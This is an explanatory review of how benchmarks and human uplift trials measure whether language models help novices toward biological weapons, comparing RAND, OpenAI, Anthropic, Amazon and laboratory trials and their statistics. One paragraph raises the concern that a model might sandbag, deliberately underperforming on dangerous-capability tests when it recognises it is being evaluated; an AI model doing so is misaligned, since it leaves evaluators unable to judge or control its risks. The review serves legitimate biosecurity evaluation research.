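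Suppose evaluators think there is a 20% chance that a new model could guide a novice in making a weapon, and any model capable of this would pass a certain test 95% of the time (these figures are invented). If only 10% of harmless models pass, then failing the test lowers the probability that the model is dangerous to about 1%, and passing raises it to about 70%. Now suppose models have improved so much that 90% of harmless ones pass too. Passing then raises the probability only from 20% to about 21%.

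Anthropic faced this problem in 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards. The company could no longer clearly rule out that the model was dangerous, though it had not established that it was. Ho and Berg thought the decision was largely justified, even though they found no strong evidence in existing tests that models could enable amateurs to build weapons. These judgements are compatible because precaution requires only that a serious risk remain plausible.

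In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) use examples of models' answers to argue that these systems can already guide motivated users towards a biological weapon. They want new benchmarks that follow the structure of the whole task and cover the key elements of success. Such benchmarks would be an improvement, because a model can score highly on isolated questions and still miss a step the task requires.

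*Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes an account of an exercise in which two leading experts in pandemic science tested whether GPT-6.2 Astra would produce ideas for new biological threats. They used open-ended prompts to imitate an early-stage adversary without specialised knowledge, and worked with a version of the model that lacked the usual safeguards. The experts found it weak at combining known concepts into creative or novel scenarios. This is some reassurance about novel weapons, but it provides little evidence about known ones, for which an attacker would not need an original idea, or about what a specialist could get from the model with more detailed prompts.

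OpenAI has also begun to test skills closer to research. According to Turner, one exploratory test uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics to see how well a model predicts which hypotheses an experiment will support. Another covers the invention of new computational methods. In a third, GPT-6.2 Astra had to run a simulated several-week laboratory project with harmless organisms, without further guidance. OpenAI has not decided what result on the simulated project would be worrying, so it cannot yet use that test to rule a danger in or out.

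A test can rule out a dangerous skill only if the model also performs as well as it can. Mowshowitz worries about sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on a test, and notes that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than its predecessor did. He offers no evidence that it sandbagged in biology. But if a model can tell that evaluators are measuring a dangerous skill, a poor score is less reassuring than it would have been in 2023.

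### What question answering leaves out

An expert who writes a benchmark question does much of the work that a user would otherwise have to do. Each VCT question includes the relevant details, leaves out most of the irrelevant ones and has an answer. A novice whose experiment has failed may not know which details to report, or may ask about the wrong step. A good adviser would ask questions in return, but Cai notes that the VCT covers only single exchanges, so it cannot measure how well a model gets the facts from a confused user. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) treats whether better benchmark scores mean more help for novices as an open question, which only trials with human users can answer.

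Real evidence is also messier than a test question. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, introduces a benchmark of 100 routine tasks with raw experimental data. It responds to a concern that earlier benchmarks used charts and images selected for scientific papers, while everyday laboratory work involves failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations. An earlier OpenAI benchmark, LifeSciBench, included tasks with incomplete evidence. Slashdot's *OpenAI Announces Benchmarks for AI Life Sciences Research* reported in June 2026 that the company's best model had failed 63.9% of it. That model has since been replaced, but the result shows how much worse models could do on messier problems at a time when they were already beating experts on the VCT.

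Wrong answers also matter more in a laboratory, where they can waste weeks of work, than on the VCT, where they lose a point. A virologist who receives ten suggestions, two of them bad, may recognise the bad ones and benefit from the rest. A novice is less likely to recognise them, especially if all ten are equally fluent. A model with a given score can therefore be more useful to someone who already knows the field.

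Longer projects give an adviser more chances to make a mistake. If a project required 30 independent decisions and an adviser got each one right 95% of the time, the chance of getting all 30 right would be about 21%. At 99%, it would be about 74%. This calculation is too pessimistic when people can notice a failure and repeat the step, as they do in most laboratory work. But it shows why the ability to recover from mistakes may matter more than answering the first question well, and a set of unconnected questions cannot measure that ability.

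The VCT covers tacit knowledge that an experienced colleague could explain if asked, such as why a procedure tends to fail, but not manual skill, which people acquire by handling equipment and samples. Sceptics consider the need for manual skill a main reason to doubt that models can make novices dangerous. Ho and Berg agree that written tests miss this skill but suspect that some sceptics overstate its importance, because virologists discussing the risks do not generally treat it as more important than the other obstacles.

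Benchmarks can also understate what a model offers, because a user can ask follow-up questions and an agent can run software and check its own output. Cai reports that agents matched the median expert on a set of biological tasks that involved writing laboratory protocols or scripts, provided the models did not refuse. SecureBio then tried some of the protocols in a laboratory, and they worked.

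## Measuring uplift in planning and computer-based tasks

Unlike benchmarks, uplift trials include human users. In most trials so far, participants write a plan or solve biology problems on a computer. This is cheaper and safer than laboratory work but leaves out all hands-on work.

### How an uplift trial works

Researchers running a trial of novices first need to find people who can follow a technical answer but could not have worked it out alone. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a very large planning trial, run by a team from Amazon and Nemesys Insights, that set a minimum and a maximum level of training. For biology, participants needed at least one college course in a relevant life science but could not have finished a degree in the field. A badly chosen group can hide a real effect,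 because people above the maximum may have little to gain from a model and people below the minimum may not understand its answers.

Participants are then randomly assigned to work with or without the model. If they chose for themselves, people who were already good with AI would probably pick the model, and the researchers would mistake those people's skill for the model's help. Random assignment evens out such differences on average, but not reliably in small groups. In a group of nine, one person who scores 45 points more than expected raises the group's average by five points.

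The control group normally has only the internet, which is harder to arrange than it used to be. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a benchmark-reporting standard with provisional recommendations on uplift studies, warns that search engines now include AI, that controls may use a chatbot after hours, and that participants who know each other may share information. All of these shrink the measured effect. Suppose people score 25% without a model and 63% with one. If a fifth of the controls secretly use a model, the control average rises to about 33%, and the measured gain falls from 38 points to 30.

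Researchers also decide which version of the model to provide. A version without safeguards shows how much the model could help, while the public version, which may refuse some requests, shows how much help an ordinary user would get. Developers may update a model during a trial, so that members of the same group use different versions. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) therefore recommends keeping the same version throughout.

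Participants may need training, since people who are new to models often get less out of them. They also need a reason to try, because someone on an hourly wage may stop at the first plausible answer, while an attacker might persist for months. *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns that incentives may have a dramatic effect on performance.

The task has to be a harmless stand-in, such as a written plan that nobody carries out or a set of questions about laboratory problems. Its design affects how much a model can help. If the organisers give everyone the key scientific paper, nobody has to search for it, and that search may be where a model helps most. A short time limit may favour the group with the model, because the control group needs longer to find and read sources.

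Specialists then grade the work without knowing who had a model. Gupta and colleagues had staff remove phrases that would reveal this. Blinding is still imperfect, because text written with a model tends to be longer and more structured. Longer answers can also score higher if controls find the same details but do not write them down. To limit this, Gupta and colleagues told graders not to penalise brief notes when the writer could probably have expanded them.

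Finally, researchers should define success before they see the results. If they make 20 independent comparisons and the model has no effect on any of them, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass the usual 5% test of statistical significance. Gupta and colleagues required a difference to remain significant after a correction for multiple comparisons and to cover at least 10% of the scale. It also had to appear both when people used the model to write a plan from scratch and when they used it to revise one. This strict rule reduces false alarms but makes it easier to miss a modest real effect.

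### The first trials

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes an early trial at RAND, an American research institute, that used models from the summer of 2023. Twelve teams of three played attackers. In each of four scenarios, one team had only the internet and two also had a model. The teams had seven weeks, and each member could work at most 80 hours.

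Four specialists in biology and four in security scored each plan out of nine. Mouton and colleagues combined the biological and operational scores with a geometric mean, so that strength in one area could not fully make up for weakness in the other. One team scored 1.25 for biology and 4.50 for operations, which gave

√(1.25 × 4.50) ≈ 2.37,

rather than the ordinary average of about 2.88.

Teams with a model averaged 3.30 and teams without one averaged 3.52. The difference of 0.22 points was not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and a difference that small was very unlikely to be with so few teams. The published scores imply a 95% interval from roughly 1.2 points worse with a model to 0.8 points better, so the trial provides little evidence about small gains. It is more informative about the quality of the plans, none of which the specialists considered satisfactory. Even a gain of 0.8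 points would have left the average plan with multiple flaws.

One of the two models refused many detailed questions, so its users went back to the internet. The trial therefore tested the models' safeguards as well as their knowledge. Results from three additional teams suggested that the choice of people mattered more than access to a model. Two of these teams had little experience of biology or AI, and they had the lowest and third-lowest scores of the 15 despite having access to models. The third had a lot of AI experience and scored highest, at 5.24, but Mouton and colleagues attributed its success in biology mainly to careful reading of academic papers. Its score was also probably too high, because only four specialists graded the plan and they skipped the formal discussion that had lowered the other teams' scores by more than half a point on average.

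OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a larger trial, with 50 biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience and 50 student-level participants. A randomly chosen half of each group had GPT-4 as well as the internet. Everyone received five research tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat, in a supervised session of up to five hours. OpenAI trained the participants to use the model, and the graders did not know who had used it.

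On a ten-point scale, GPT-4 raised average accuracy by 0.88 points for the experts and 0.25 for the students. It raised completeness by 0.82 and 0.41 points, respectively. None of these gains was statistically significant. The experts may have gained more because they could ask better questions, or because only they had a research version that did not refuse. The trial cannot separate these two explanations.

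Walsh (2024) reports in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that critics objected to OpenAI's correction for multiple comparisons, without which the results would have been significant. Such a correction requires stronger evidence from each comparison. With ten comparisons, for example, the most common version lowers the significance threshold for each from 5% to 0.5%. This helps researchers avoid false discoveries, but in an early-warning system a missed danger may be worse than a false alarm. Removing the correction would not change the size of the gain, and OpenAI acknowledged that it did not know whether a gain of that size was meaningful.

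Walsh also criticises the scoring, which gave participants who missed an early step no credit for later ones. Someone who made one early mistake could therefore score about the same as someone who knew nothing. The rule reflects how later steps depend on earlier ones, but it could hide a good deal of help with the later steps.

### Anthropic's 2025 planning trial

In May 2025, Anthropic reported a much larger effect in the system card for Claude Opus 4. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control participants had basic internet resources, and the other participants also had Claude without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed list of key steps.

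The controls averaged 25%, and people with Claude Opus 4 averaged 63%, which Anthropic reports as a 2.53-fold uplift. People with Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model, averaged 42%, or 1.70 times the controls' score. But every participant's plan contained critical failures.

Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) presents these results as an update to RAND's, on the grounds that models had improved substantially since 2023. That probably explains part of the difference, since the stronger models did help more than an older one, Claude Sonnet 3.7, which had produced an uplift of 1.53 times under a comparable rubric. But the trials used different tasks and scoring, and only RAND's teams had to deal with refusals, so the change from no measurable effect to 2.53 times cannot be attributed entirely to better models.

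Anthropic had decided that an uplift of up to 2.8 times would keep the risk acceptable. An uplift of at least five times, or a gain of at least 80 percentage points, would mean significant additional risk. Claude Opus 4's uplift was below 2.8 times, but too close to it for Anthropic to rule out the danger.

### Ratios, gains and absolute levels

The same result can sound alarming or reassuring depending on how someone reports it. The first row below is Anthropic's result, and the others are invented for comparison.

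| | Controls | With a model | Ratio | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's trial | 25% | 63% | 2.5 | 38 |
| Same ratio, much weaker controls | 2% | 5% | 2.5 | 3 |
| Same gain, stronger controls | 50% | 88% | 1.8 | 38 |
| Anthropic's controls, perfect plans with a model | 25% | 100% | 4.0 | 75 |

The ratio compares the model with the internet, so it supports the claim that Claude gave planners something that searching did not. But it depends heavily on how well the controls did. In the second row, the ratio is the same even though the plans are nearly worthless.

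The gain shows how much the plans improved, and it is less sensitive to a very low control score. But it does not show whether the resulting plans were good. A rise from 5% to 43% is the same gain as a rise from 60% to 98%, though the second would probably be much more worrying.

The absolute level matters most for that judgement. The 63% score is the share of marks that the plans earned, not the chance that they would work. A plan can earn most of the marks and still fail because of one mistake. Every plan contained critical failures, so none would have worked as written. The trial therefore supports the claim that Claude made novices much better planners, but not that it made them capable of an attack.

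The gain still matters when plans contain critical failures, because a real attacker might correct them. Anthropic says that people with its Claude 4 models made substantially fewer critical failures. Suppose a control participant's plan has five, a plan made with a model has two, and the attacker has a 50% chance of correcting each one. The chance of correcting them all is about 3% for the first plan and 25% for the second, a ratio of eight. If the attacker could almost never correct a failure, both chances would be close to zero. A ratio of scores can therefore understate or overstate the change in risk.

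As the last row shows, no model could have reached either of Anthropic's upper limits, however dangerous it was. Controls scored 25%, so even perfect plans would have produced an uplift of only four times and a gain of only 75 points. The lower limit of 2.8 times was reachable with a score of 70%, but Claude Opus 4 fell seven points short.

The ratio is also imprecise. Anthropic gives both averages with a margin of 13 points. The ratio would be 1.3 if the controls really averaged 38% and the model group 50%, and 6.3 if they averaged 12% and 76%. These combinations are extreme, but they show that a limit of 2.8 is too precise for a trial of this size.

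### Biology problems on a computer

Zhang and colleagues tested people on biology problems with definite answers rather than on attack plans. They used eight sets of tasks, including the Virology Capabilities Test, and recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Participants in the model group could use several leading models from early and mid-2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and compare their answers. They had up to 90 minutes for each question on most of the written tests and up to 13 hours for the longest task.

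Ten participants, mostly from subjects such as English, film and psychology, answered the written questions. They alternated between working with and without models, which controls for differences in ability. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program. They did the longer computing tasks, usually one each, with or without models.

Zhang and colleagues say that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as controls, with a 95% interval of 2.63 to 6.87. This figure is an odds ratio. Odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. The controls were right about 5% of the time, so their odds were

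0.05 / 0.95 ≈ 0.053.

Multiplying the control group's odds by the odds ratio of 4.16 gives odds of about 0.22, or an accuracy of about 18%. Zhang and colleagues put the adjusted figure at over 17%. People with models were therefore right roughly three and a half times as often as controls, but still got more than four-fifths of the answers wrong. The gap between the odds ratio and the ratio of accuracies is larger when controls do better. If controls had been right half the time, the same odds ratio would have raised accuracy to 81%, only about 1.6 times as high.

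Novices with models did better than controls on seven of the eight sets. They scored 27.7% against 5.1% on the virology test, and 41.3% against 10.4% on a similar test about human pathogens. The exception was a long virology task, where they scored 53.4% and controls scored 58.2%, a difference too small to mean much. Zhang and colleagues had given all participants the key scientific paper for that task, so participants had to read it but not search for it. They suspect this is why the models made no difference. The researchers had also accidentally left out part of the instructions.

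Four of the sets had results from experts without AI, and novices with models did better than the experts on three. On the virology test, the experts scored 22.2%. On a test of molecular biology, the experts scored 32.5% and the novices with models 25.3%. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices had plenty of time, so the results don't show that models gave novices the skill of a specialist.

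Novices with models often did worse than models working alone. On the molecular biology test, models alone scored 49.2%, nearly twice the score of the novices who used them. Most participants tried to check the models' answers, but novices who cannot tell good answers from bad may reject good ones. Zhang and colleagues found that people who deferred more to the models tended to do better.

This result suggests that novices could gain more from the same models if they learned when to trust them, so the trial may understate the help available to a practised user. But on questions like these, a novice can score well by copying an answer without understanding it, and copying would be much less useful in a project where the person has to notice that something has gone wrong.

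The main exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields. Novices with models scored 27.8%, against 21.1% for the best model alone. Zhang and colleagues suggest that working back and forth with a model helps on more open-ended problems. But the researchers stopped collecting data on this test early because some participants had found questions from it online, so the result is weak evidence that people add to what the model can do alone.

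Participants were overconfident with or without models, though models reduced this somewhat. When people with models said they were 100% sure, they were right about 45% of the time, compared with 35% for controls.

Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of participants with access to models did not indicate difficulty getting past safeguards. This mostly shows that few people complained of refusals while answering test questions. Safeguards might respond differently to someone who asked for help with a weapon.

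### A larger trial with no clear gain in biology

Gupta and colleagues tested an unreleased Amazon model on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear planning. They invited more than 7,000 people and obtained plans from 527 participants or teams. One group worked without the model and another had it from the start. A third wrote a plan without the model on the first day and revised it with the model on the second. Sixty-seven specialists graded the plans.

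The model produced no material uplift in biology by the criteria Gupta and colleagues set in advance. They confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons, which do harm through radiation without a nuclear explosion. Amazon then added safeguards in that area, and a repeat test showed no uplift above the threshold.

The graders nevertheless rated the model's instruction as expert-level or better in 19% of the biology plans made with its help. Expert-level answers therefore did not lead to much better plans, which supports distinguishing the information a model can provide from what a novice can do with it.

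Amazon's result is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's. Amazon's model may have been weaker in biology than Claude Opus 4, and its users had six hours to write a plan from scratch, rather than the two days Anthropic allowed. The graders used different scales, and Amazon strictly limited how much education its participants could have. Later trials with PhD-level scientists cannot settle the disagreement because they tested a different group of users.

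The people who revised their plans with the model also had four more hours to work, and no group revised its plans without a model. Any improvement on the second day could therefore have come partly from the extra time. Even with the extra time, the biology plans showed no material gain, which makes the negative result somewhat stronger.

### Small samples, private thresholds and graded plans

Critics are right that most of these trials were small. OpenAI's expert groups had 25 people each, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least about 0.8 standard deviations (a measure of how much individuals' scores vary). With nine people in each group, the difference would have to be about 1.4. Amazon's biology groups were large enough to detect a difference of about 0.5, before any correction for multiple comparisons. Amazon's negative result is therefore much better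 evidence against a moderate effect than the two negative results from 2024, at least for the model it tested.

Anthropic's trial was small, so a few unusual participants could have changed the averages considerably. This is a bigger concern than the risk of missing an effect, since the trial found a large one. Zhang and colleagues collected many more answers, but all those on the written tests came from ten people. Asking more questions makes the estimate for those ten more precise, but they may still not be typical of novices.

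*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a significance level of 0.5% for new claims, instead of the usual 5%. For OpenAI's experts, this would raise the smallest difference researchers could reliably detect from about 0.8 standard deviations to more than one. Positive findings would be more trustworthy, but a dangerous model could more easily appear safe. A developer that wants to show a model is safe should instead report the largest effect that is plausible given the data.

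*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) recommends almost the opposite: uplift studies should aim to describe in rich detail how a model changes people's work, and formal hypothesis testing does not make sense for them. Such description was valuable in RAND's trial, where interviews and chat records revealed that refusals had limited one of the models, something average scores alone could not have shown. But a company that has promised stronger safeguards above a certain level of uplift still needs to estimate how much uplift its model provides.

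Outsiders often find it hard to check why a threshold was set at a particular level. Anthropic says that it bases its limits on its own threat analysis and that some of its thresholds and results are too sensitive to publish, although it shares its full assessment with outside testing partners. Secrecy about the details of an attack is justified, but it is less clear why the general reasoning behind a number like 2.8 should be secret, especially when the number is used to help decide whether a model needs more protection.

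Gupta and colleagues explain some of their thresholds, which lets outsiders criticise those choices. Of 89 known biological plots in which someone apparently intended to release an agent, 23 (about 26%) led to its use, so they asked whether the graders' average estimate of the probability of successful delivery reached 26%. But recorded plots may differ a good deal from a plan written in an afternoon, and a probability below 26% could still be unacceptable if the harm were large enough.

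Developers also have an interest in the outcome when they test their own models. Without falsifying anything, a company could choose participants, tasks or thresholds that make its model look safer. Blind grading by outsiders only partly solves this, because the company has usually already designed the trial. But Walsh points out that independent researchers may not have access to unreleased models or to versions without safeguards. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (July 2025) compared seven developers and credited only Anthropic with a human uplift trial. Stopping companies from testing their own models would therefore have left very little evidence. It would be better to give outside researchers the same access and let them set the criteria before the trial begins.

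The most serious limitation is that graders score plans rather than outcomes. In Amazon's trial, technical specialists gave the biology plans made with the model an average 7% chance of delivering the agent as intended, while specialists in security and terrorism gave them 25%. Nobody could carry out a plan to see which group was closer. A larger trial would make these averages more precise without showing whether the graders were right. Researchers can partly check such estimates by having novices do harmless work in a real laboratory, as one team did in 2025.

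## Measuring uplift in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) describes a study by Active Site, a research non-profit, of 153 people with little or no practical experience. They spent eight weeks in the summer of 2025 working on five harmless tasks that stood in for the longer work of making a virus from scratch. About half had only the internet, and the others also had the leading language models of the time. The models made no clear difference to how many people finished the most important tasks.

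### How the trial worked

The researchers accepted only people with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Most were undergraduates. Half came from biological subjects, about a third from other sciences, engineering or mathematics, and the rest from the humanities and elsewhere. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 77 people to the model group and 76 to the control group.

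Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Staff taught them safety but no techniques. Each task came with a goal but no method, so participants had to work out what to do and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked.

The first task was a warm-up in measuring very small volumes of liquid. The next three were the core tasks: keeping human cells alive over several generations, assembling pieces of DNA, and using cells to produce a harmless virus. The fifth was measuring the amount of RNA in a sample. The researchers decided in advance that the main outcome would be completion of all three core tasks, because someone who failed any of them could not make a virus.

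The model group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without the filters that normally screen for dangerous requests. GPT-5 became available about two weeks before the study ended. For the control group, the researchers blocked language models on the study computers, including the AI summaries in search engines. Four of the 76 controls admitted they had occasionally used AI anyway, but leaving them out did not change any of the conclusions.

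Assessors tested the samples without knowing which group they came from. This blinding works better than in a planning trial, because a dish of cells looks the same whoever advised the person who grew it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board. According to Hong and colleagues, the funders advised on the design but had no authority over it.

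### What the novices achieved

Five people in the control group completed all three core tasks, and four people in the model group did.

| Task | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes (warm-up) | 78% | 82% |
| Keeping human cells alive (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |
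| **All three core tasks** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** |

The risk ratio, the success rate with models divided by the rate without them, was 0.79 for the main outcome. Its 95% interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models greatly reducing the success rate, having no effect on it or more than doubling it.

The model group did better on four of the five separate tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant in the main analysis, which included everyone. The cell task came closest (p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% of the model group and 63% of the controls succeeded at it, a significant difference (p = 0.025). People with models also finished this task about six days sooner on average and needed fewer attempts. These p-values are not corrected for testing several tasks, so one significant result is not conclusive. But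 the differences in success, speed and number of attempts all favor the model group, and together they are reasonable evidence that models helped people look after cells.

The cell task was also easier than the researchers expected. More than half of the control group completed it without a teacher, although people usually learn this kind of work from an experienced colleague.

The few who completed all three core tasks were probably unusually able or persistent. In the control group, 18% assembled the DNA and 12% produced the virus. If the two had been unrelated, about 2% would have done both, but at least 6.6% did. Scores on a reasoning test also predicted who would succeed with the cells. The main result therefore depends on a few strong participants, and random assignment could easily have put one or two more of them in either group. If two more people in the model group had succeeded,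 the risk ratio would have been about 1.2 instead of 0.79.

### What the trial could have detected

Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates, assuming that 18.8% of the controls and 40.4% of the model group would complete the core tasks. With about 75 people in each group, they would have had a 90% chance of detecting a difference that large. But the DNA and virus tasks were much harder than pilot tests and expert advice had suggested, and so few people succeeded that the trial lost much of its statistical power to detect a real effect.

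Because five controls succeeded, the model group would have needed 13 successes, or 17%, to pass the researchers' chosen significance test. The observed rate can fall below the true rate by chance, so the true rate would have to be about 20%, roughly three times the controls' rate, to give an 80% chance of detection by a standard approximation. Hong and colleagues calculate that if models had doubled the odds of success, to a completion rate of about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

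A negative result counts against an effect only to the extent that the trial would have detected it. If models did nothing, a trial like this would come out negative about 95% of the time. If they tripled the success rate, it would come out negative about 20% of the time. A negative result is therefore nearly five times as likely with no effect as with a tripling, which makes the trial fairly good evidence against a tripling. But a negative result is only about one and a half times as likely with no effect as with a doubling of the odds, so the trial is almost no evidence against a doubling.

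The interval supports the same conclusion, since its upper end of 2.62 makes a threefold improvement unlikely. The interval for the difference between the groups runs from 9.9 percentage points worse with models to 6.9 points better. In his model of expected deaths, Righetti assumed that a future AI system would raise science graduates' laboratory success by 10 points. The trial suggests that the models of mid-2025 did not raise novices' success by that much, at least within eight weeks. It provides much weaker evidence on whether they raised it by two or three points.

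### Signs of partial help

Because so few people completed the core tasks, Hong and colleagues also combined the evidence from all five tasks. They used a Bayesian model, which gives probabilities for different sizes of effect, and allowed for differences between tasks and between people. They estimated that access to language models made success at a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and that there was about an 86% probability that the effect was positive.

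The same analysis gave a ratio of 1.3 for completing all three core tasks, even though fewer people in the model group had done so. The estimate is higher than the observed ratio because it draws on the results of the separate tasks, and the model group did better on most of them. Combining the results this way is sensible if models help similarly across tasks, but misleading if they help with some and hinder others. The researchers also chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than one they had committed to in advance. The models most plausibly gave a modest benefit, but they may have given none.

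The model group also made more progress within the tasks. The researchers divided the four tasks after the warm-up into 22 steps, from starting work to final success. The share of participants who reached a given step was higher in the model group for 21 of the 22, the exception being final success at assembling DNA. This is weaker evidence than a lead on 21 of 22 independent measures would be, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has also passed the first four. If models only encouraged more people to start, the model group could still lead at many later steps without further help.

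The researchers had also registered one intermediate milestone for each task, and the results on these were more mixed. The model group was ahead on three of the four later tasks, but ten people in each group reached the milestone for producing the virus. None of the differences was statistically significant. An attacker would need to finish the work, so help with early steps matters mainly if people who get further would succeed with more time, and the eight-week study was too short to test that.

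When the researchers asked which resources had helped, both groups named YouTube most often, ahead of any single language model. The model group split its votes among several products, so videos did not necessarily help more than models as a whole. But many participants evidently wanted to watch someone do the work. It is easier to learn how to handle a delicate sample, or what healthy cells look like, from a demonstration than from written instructions.

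Between the second week and the eighth, participants with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while those without them became more convinced that models would have helped. Both groups reported similar levels of effort and frustration, so the first group's growing disappointment probably had more to do with the models than with the difficulty of the work.

People in the model group may not have used all the help the model could give. They sent an average of 23 messages a day, but 40% never uploaded an image, such as a photo of their work. Hong and colleagues found no significant link between heavier use or more images and success with the cells. That comparison cannot show whether heavier use helps, because people who were struggling may have asked more questions.

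### How wrong advice contributed to failure

The low success rate at assembling DNA seemed at first to show how much practical skill matters. Of the 77 people in the model group, 60 requested materials, and Hong and colleagues counted 56 of those requests as correct. Only 12 people went on to succeed. By that count, most people had a sound plan but could not carry it out.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) reported a reanalysis by researchers at SecureBio and RAND that revised this account. Many of the 56 had requested several pieces of DNA, only some of which were correct. The researchers used participants' laboratory notebooks to find out which pieces they had combined in their last attempt. Twenty-seven people had used a wrong combination, and four more had the right combination but the wrong method of joining it. Only 29 people had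 a plan that could have worked.

Of the 65 people who failed at this task, 17 never requested materials, 31 used a combination or method that could not work, and 17 had a workable plan but did not get the right product. Faulty plans account for nearly two-thirds of the failures among those who requested materials.

The conversation transcripts showed that models had often given incorrect advice. Choosing the pieces was done entirely on a computer, and Rodriguez and colleagues had expected models to do it well when they had enough information. Twelve of the 56 people (21%) succeeded at the practical work, but the rate rises to 41% if only the 29 people with workable plans are counted.

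The 41% may be too high as an estimate for novices in general. People who chose the right pieces may also have been more careful in the laboratory, and some of the others would probably have failed there even with a good plan, so Rodriguez and colleagues call it an upper figure. The model may not have been to blame for every faulty plan, since a participant could have left out information or ignored a correct answer. Wrong advice also cannot explain why the control group, which had no model, did badly. About 14 of the 76 controls assembled the DNA, slightly more than in the model group. The most likely explanation is that the task was hard for everyone and that the models' mistakes cancelled much of the help they might have given.

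The reanalysis also compared the advice of the 2025 models with that of 2026 models. The newer models no longer made several of the mistakes that had mattered, and they handled badly written questions much better. For novices, the second improvement may matter as much as the first. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that a trial with newer models could find more uplift.

As a rough estimate, if better advice had led all 60 people who requested materials to use a workable plan, and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 would have assembled the DNA instead of 12. But only 14 people in the model group produced the harmless virus, and the main outcome required both. Even perfect advice about DNA could therefore have raised the number who completed all three core tasks from four to at most 14, unless it also freed time for the virus task. Fourteen would have been 18% of the group, nearly three times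 the controls' rate and just enough for a statistically significant result.

The reanalysis is therefore a good reason not to apply the 2025 result to current models, but it is much weaker evidence that current models would have a large effect, because nobody in it used the newer models at the bench. A model that answers researchers' test questions correctly may still get an incomplete question from a confused novice, and the novice would still have to carry out a correct plan over eight weeks of practical work. The experience of professionals also suggests caution. According to Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, a 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT found that researchers use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory. Novices might gain more, however, because professionals already know the basics.

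### The Los Alamos pilot

The result of a smaller trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory looked more favourable to models. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes ten employees with no laboratory experience who attempted a routine three-day task with harmless bacteria. All ten had the internet, and five also had OpenAI's o1 model.

One of the five controls finished on the first attempt, compared with three of the five people who had the model. After a second attempt, three controls and four people in the model group had finished. A final test found the intended product in samples from two controls and three people in the model group. The model group was ahead each time, but by only one or two people. If the model had made no difference, the model group would still have led by at least two people after the first attempt about a quarter of the time.

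The staff also helped people who were stuck, sometimes by suggesting another question for the model, and gave brief guidance before a second attempt. A novice working alone would not have had this help, so the completion rates are hard to interpret. The researchers say that the results are consistent with uplift but that the trial was too small to establish it.

Their observations are more useful than the totals. In early tests, a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak repeatedly told people to press a red button on equipment that had none. Volunteers found the video and voice distracting and mostly went back to text. The o1 model seemed to avoid the equipment problem, but people complained that its long answers slowed them down. A written benchmark would miss all of these problems because they arise when a person works with the model in the laboratory.

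The Los Alamos team also thought its task was too easy, because most of the controls eventually finished it. It recommends tasks that almost nobody can complete without a model, so that any help is easy to see. The Active Site trial shows the drawback of this advice when the help is modest. If 6.6% of controls succeed and a model multiplies that rate by 1.4, a trial needs about 1,300 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If 40% of controls succeed, it needs about 120 per group to detect the same relative increase. Very hard tasks are good for detecting a model that turns failure into success, but moderately hard tasks are better for measuring a small improvement.

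### The forecasts

Most of the forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues had expected models to help more than they did, and so had Hong and colleagues.

| Completion of all three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption used to plan the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters' median forecast | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
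| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' median forecasts fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists. The virologists erred mostly by underestimating how hard the work is for beginners. Their medians imply that models would raise the success rate by about a third, close to the estimate from the later pooled analysis. The superforecasters were nearly right about the controls' success rate but expected models to double it. Specialists may forget how difficult their routine work was when they started, and that mistake would affect any estimate of how many people could make a virus with or without AI.

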